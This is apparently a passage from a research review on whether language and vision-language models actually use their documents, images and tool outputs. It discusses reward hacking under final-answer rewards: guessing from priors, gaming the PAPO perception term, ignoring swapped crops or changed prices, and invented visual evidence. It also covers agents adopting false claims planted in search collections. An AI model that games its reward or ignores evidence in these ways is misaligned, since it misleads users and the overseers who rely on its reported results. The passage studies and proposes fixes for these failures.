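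Whether a model should follow a false document depends on the task. A summary of a contract should report what the contract states, even if the contract is wrong, while an answer to a factual question should be true. Sometimes the documents do not contain enough information to answer the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instructs models to reply "I don't know" in this case.

### Judges of faithfulness to documents

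Developers who want to train for faithfulness at scale need a model that can judge it. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 preference pairs with retrieved documents, and the best ranked 78.3% correctly. Models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to select better responses in actual RAG tasks.

ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark from 2025, has separate response pairs for refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), most open-weight models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above the 50% expected by chance on this benchmark. Many preferred the shorter response, which helped them on conciseness and hurt them on completeness. They also often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the documents were insufficient. Both preferences are response-only shortcuts, and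 the benchmark reveals them because its categories reward opposite choices.

DPO on pairs from this benchmark and a legal one improved results in most categories, and a tuned Ministral-8B had the best overall result. But the training and test pairs come partly from the same source, so the tuned judges may have learned new cues specific to it. Replacing the documents and checking whether the rankings change would show how much the judges rely on the documents.

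Human annotations can help a judge detect hallucinations. FaithJudge, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), gives the judge the summary to be checked and nine others of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. It outperformed existing detectors, but it works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

The definition of faithfulness can also cause errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, applied a standard metric called RAGAS to 20 answers. The metric counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, although this was the right reply when the documents were incomplete. A stronger judge also found more added claims, which raised the measured rate from 0.25 to 0.56 for one model and from 0.26 to 0.41 for another.

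Such errors matter more when the judge's score becomes a training reward. In CRAFT, the method in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge checks whether a model's written reasoning is consistent and whether the documents support it. The average of these checks is the reward. Unlike a search agent, the model does not choose its documents. If the judge prefers attempted answers to refusals, training could teach the model to guess.

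The four-cell test would be a quick way to check a judge before training. The judge would rate "United Kingdom" and "United States" for faithfulness to the true passage and then to the false one. A judge that relies on memory would prefer "United Kingdom" both times, and would then penalise a model for accurately reporting the false passage.

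## Rewards for final answers and agents that call tools

When a question has one correct answer, developers can train a model without a judge. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The wording of the response doesn't affect the reward, so this removes the response-only shortcuts found in preference pairs. But when the question is about an image, a model can often guess the answer from the question alone, and a correct guess gets the same reward as an answer based on the image.

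### How guesses earn rewards

Many of these methods use GRPO, which reinforces the responses that score above the average of their group. A response's *advantage* is the distance of its reward from that average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing.

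Suppose 70% of the slides of some cancer show necrosis. A model that always answers "present" earns an average reward of 0.7 without using the slides. It should learn to use them from the other 30%, but it rarely gives the correct answer on those. If it answers "present" 98% of the time whatever the slide shows, the probability that five responses to a slide without necrosis include a correct one is only $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$. In about nine out of ten such groups, every response is wrong, so training has no correct answer to reinforce. In DPO, by contrast, a pair on which a shortcut fails keeps a high weight.

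Failures of this kind fall under the broader term *multimodal reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes them partly to checks that cover only the final text and ignore what the model perceived before answering. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with imperfect rewards could lead models to refuse questions regardless of the image, or to invent visual evidence.

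### Pathology models tuned by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested three such models on CleanSlide, their pathology benchmark. These are the results on Layer B, the questions that general-purpose models tended to get wrong without the slide, with three instruction-tuned pathology models for comparison:

| Model | Tuned by reinforcement learning | With the slide | Without the slide |
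|---|---|---|---|
| Patho-R1 | Yes | 41.67% | 39.75% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Yes | 27.39% | 27.94% |
| ScaleReasoner-R1 | Yes | 21.80% | 21.70% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | No | 39.53% | 36.83% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | No | 31.93% | 31.54% |
| LLaVA-Med | No | 32.92% | 32.90% |

The slide raised the scores of the models tuned by reinforcement learning by at most two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can earn a final-answer reward by sharpening its prior knowledge, which may explain why this training improves answers without improving the use of slides.

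The table does not show that the reward caused the problem, because the other three models gained just as little from the slide. No before-and-after comparison isolates the reinforcement learning, and the earlier comparison of Patho-R1 with its base model measures the combined effect of all its tuning. The scoring may also disadvantage models trained to reason in writing, because it takes the most probable option letter as the answer. The result varies with the data. On the external BCNB collection, MedVLM-R1 scored 32.55% with the slide and 27.74% without it.

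### Training with the images turned gray

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on the same geometry questions under four conditions that differed only in what accompanied each question. Before training, the model scored 17.5% with images and 6.8% without them.

| What accompanied the training questions | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested without images |
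|---|---|---|
| The image | +23.8 points | +3.6 points |
| A text description of the image | +17.1 points | +3.7 points |
| Nothing | +13.7 points | +4.4 points |
| A gray canvas | +12.5 points | +3.2 points |

More than half of the improvement needed no images in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the gray canvas instead of real images gave 78% of the full gain. Models trained this way still needed images at test time, so they had not learned to ignore images. They had probably learned to reason or present answers better, although the pattern held on questions where the base model already gave a readable answer.

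Longer training could make the use of images worse. After 400 steps with real images, two runs scored 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry benchmark, but their accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from the base model's 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right on both of two versions of the plot. The models did lose grounding during training, but the final-answer reward may not be the cause. These runs also trained the vision encoder, and long training can erode skills that the data do not exercise. In the shorter runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training with real images improved the same skill by 3.5 points.

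Ye and colleagues then kept the reward and changed the questions. They drew scenes of labelled points and asked questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point was. They also made a second version of the scene with that point moved sideways, so the same question had a different answer. After 100 training steps, the larger model's accuracy on new, crowded scenes had risen from 42.5% to 87.5%. At step 30, training with real images beat training with gray canvases by an average of 35.4 percentage points over four runs.

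Adding a caption that usually gave away the answer cut the gain at step 30 from 32.3 points to 12.0, even though the model still earned nearly full reward in training. A final-answer reward can therefore teach a model to use images if there is no easier way to earn it. This evidence comes from artificial plots, and training only on them lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one-third artificial plots kept that accuracy at 51.9% and achieved over 80% of the gain.

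### Perception-aware policy optimization

Another approach leaves the questions alone and adds a term to the objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, rewards the model for giving its response a different probability when most of the image is hidden. With $m$ as the image, $m'$ as a masked copy, $q$ as the question and $y$ as the response, it maximises

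$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid m',q)\big) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

The divergence is the new perception term, with weight $\gamma$. The last two terms penalise entropy, the randomness of the model's output, with the original and the masked image. Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence from the ratio of the two probabilities:

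$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid m',q)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \rho - \ln \rho - 1$$

If the response is equally likely with both images, $\rho = 1$ and the term is zero. The term is 0.31 if the response is twice as likely with the original image, and 6.7 if it is ten times as likely.

Like mDPO's conditional loss, this term holds the response fixed and compares two images, but it has no sigmoid to flatten it, so it can grow without limit. It also rewards a difference in either direction, so a response half as likely with the original image as with the masked one still earns 0.19. The term applies to wrong responses as well as correct ones, so only the ordinary reward favours the correct ones.

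The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | All benchmarks, GRPO | All benchmarks, PAPO | Vision-dependent, GRPO | Vision-dependent, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

PAPO helped most on questions that depend on the image, as intended, and misreadings of the image fell by 30.5%. However, three-quarters of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on vision-dependent questions came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's largest headline figure, a relative improvement of 17.5%, comes from a comparison with a different baseline, DAPO, which collapsed late in training.

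A model can game the perception term by making its response very unlikely with the masked image, without reading the original any better. When Wang and colleagues doubled $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.04, the smaller model collapsed and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%. Without the entropy penalties, a larger model collapsed at 0.02 and began to put unrelated words into its reasoning. Its entropy rose with both images, so the full method penalises both. Hiding the whole image made collapse more likely than hiding 60% of it. Wang and colleagues think a black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content, much as a damaged rejected image can teach a model to recognise damage.

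Several later methods use image dependence to decide where the ordinary reward should apply most strongly. PGPO, from *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), measures how much the prediction of each token changes when the image is missing. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes VPPO, which scales each response's advantage by its dependence on the image and updates only the most dependent tokens. Its own method, CICA, handles questions with several images and also reweights the advantage, without an extra loss. Reweighting seems safer than PAPO's separate term, because dependence on the image is not rewarded by itself. A wrong response has a negative advantage, so a larger weight discourages it more. CFPO is closer to PAPO and pushes the model's predictions away from those it makes when key visual details are suppressed.

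### Swapping what a tool returns

An agent gathers part of its context by calling tools, such as a search engine or a function that enlarges part of an image. It can therefore fail to use evidence either by not fetching it or by fetching it and then ignoring it.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested the second failure in models that zoom into images. Whenever a model asked for a crop, they returned a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The results on V*, a benchmark of small details in large images, were:

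| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with real ones, so the crops contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. It still had the full image, so it may not have needed the crops.

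The other models depend on their crops less than the large drops suggest. Real crops had raised Mini-o3's accuracy by only 5.5 points, but random crops lowered it by 64.2. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL often detected that the crop was not the one they had requested and kept calling until they ran out of attempts. Forcing an answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

A finer test avoids this by keeping everything before one tool call fixed, swapping only the crop that call returns, and immediately measuring the model's preference among the answer options. Wang and colleagues measured the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised the lead by 0.412 on average and a random crop by 0.359, so most of the benefit came from making a call at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised it by 0.200 and a random crop by 0.001.

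They suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers is the cause, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the crop contributed to it. They note that testing this hypothesis would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

Similar problems appear with other tools. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) changed patient records accessed through a chart-reading tool and scored how well the answers responded to the changes. Six models called the tool seven or eight times per case and retrieved the same information, but the best scored 0.273, and gpt-5.4 scored 0.050. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may act when the decisive evidence is missing, and that a conflicting claim from the requester affects them more than missing evidence does. According to *Same Simulation, Different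 Evidence* (2026), Roh and Han (2026) found in tool logs that search agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. Automatically rejecting such answers raised accuracy.

### Search agents and deleted evidence

The best before-and-after evidence on final-answer rewards for agents comes from *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which deleted the passages that answered a question so that the right reply was to abstain. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps with a reward for exactly matching the answer key, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. Abstention fell because a wrong guess and an abstention both earn zero, and a guess is sometimes right.

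But every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so most of what the training removed was general caution rather than sensitivity to evidence.

Yang and colleagues also added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true passage in place. This overturned 58% to 73% of the agents' previously correct answers. The main failure here was that agents stopped searching too early. Three of the agents adopted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they retrieved the true passage, and in 70% to 85% when they did not.

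Their remedy gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer if the agent has retrieved the true passage, 0.25 if it has not, and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Abstaining on an answerable question gets 0, so once the agent has retrieved the passage, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They set $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes this threshold only about 9%. Before training with these rewards, the model learns from examples of agents that kept searching past the false copies.

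With eight false copies, the trained Qwen model adopted the false claim in 28.9% of cases, down from 58.8%. The examples mattered most, since reinforcement learning without them left the rate at 69.4%. Giving the full reward without the true passage hardly changed the rate. The trained model abstained only slightly more often when the evidence was deleted (37.6% of questions) than when it was intact (27.8%).

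Other methods reward the search itself. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search according to the information its documents add over a random set. Using no documents as the comparison instead lowered average accuracy from 43.0% to 40.3%, because removing the documents also shortens the prompt. *Search-G1* (2026) adds rewards for relying on the evidence and for searching only when necessary. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) changes the questions instead, as Ye and colleagues did for images. When its safeguards against shortcuts were removed, the estimate of how often prior knowledge was enough rose from 12.7% to 26.1%. Agents trained on two of the weakened versions scored 58.1 and 54.9 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 61.9 for the full version.

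### A price lookup with a changed price

Suppose a user asks an agent to order four chairs if the total is at most $500, and mentions that they cost $120 each last year. The agent calls a price lookup, which returns $120. The agent then reports a total of $480 and places the order. Both the total and the decision to order are correct, but the agent could have taken the price from the request rather than from the lookup.

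To find out, a tester replays the conversation up to the lookup, changes the returned price to $130, and lets the agent continue. Any repeated lookup must also return $130. The correct total is now $520, and the agent should not order.

| Reply after the price changes to $130 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $520, no order | The agent used the result |
| $480, order placed | The agent neglected the result and used last year's price |
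| $520, order placed | The agent read the price but missed the limit |
| No total, a second lookup | The agent is checking, so the tester waits for its final answer |

The size of the change matters. If the price were $122, the total would be $488 and the order would still be right, so only the reported total could show that the agent had ignored the change.

Suppose the agent is correct in 48 of 50 runs with the original price and 36 of 50 with the new one, and 11 of the 14 failures report $480. Its accuracy falls from 96% to 72%, and it clearly ignored the result in 22% of the changed runs. A control that changes only the product's warehouse code measures how often the answer changes when it shouldn't. In the last variant, the price is missing, so the agent should look elsewhere or report that it has no current price.

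### Neglect and justified distrust

If the lookup had returned $1.30 a chair, an agent would be right not to use that price. An unchanged answer is therefore a fault only if the agent had no good reason to doubt the tool.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They put plausible errors into the results of three tools and tested 14 models. The models adopted the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another AI model, and 35.5% for a program that runs calculations. On questions the models could answer correctly without the tool, the rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after receiving altered search results. *ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate for visual tools, whose wrong outputs overturned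 a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases.

Asking the question without the tool helps to show whether a model ignored the tool's result or distrusted it. A model that reliably answers correctly on its own, as with Laika or a simple sum, has grounds to reject a conflicting result, but it has no such grounds when the question is today's price of a chair. The agent's reasoning can also help, although it does not always match the final answer. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of those runs.

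Yang and colleagues also tried to train models out of over-relying on web search results. For DPO, they paired two responses to the same false result and labeled the one that did not rely on it as preferred. For GRPO, they rewarded correct answers whether the search result was true or false.

| Model | False results adopted: untrained | DPO | GRPO | Accuracy with true results: untrained | DPO | GRPO |
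|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 67.4% | 71.3% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

A model could rank all the DPO pairs correctly by rejecting every search result, but accuracy fell only slightly when the results were true, which suggests that the models did not learn this rule. The experiment does compare models before and after preference training, but it measures excessive trust in search results. None of these studies shows that training on ordinary preference pairs makes agents neglect what their tools return.

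### Reward models for tool calls

Reward models for agents could pass such neglect on, but tests of these models mostly cover the tool calls. Two separate projects share the name ToolRM. *ToolRM* (2025) for outcome rewards uses FC-RewardBench, where a reward model must tell correct function calls from incorrect ones. *ToolRM* (2025) for agentic tool use found the wrong calls in an earlier benchmark of this kind too easy to spot, and built a harder benchmark from multi-turn conversations, with wrong calls taken from seven stronger models.

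Choosing the right call can depend on earlier results, so the longer conversations test some use of context. They do not show whether a reward model checks a final reply against what the tool returned. The chair example could test this with two fixed replies, one reporting $480 and a completed order, the other reporting $520 and no order. The reward model should score the first reply higher when the lookup returns $120 and the second higher when it returns $130. A model that always scores completed orders higher will get only the $120 case right.
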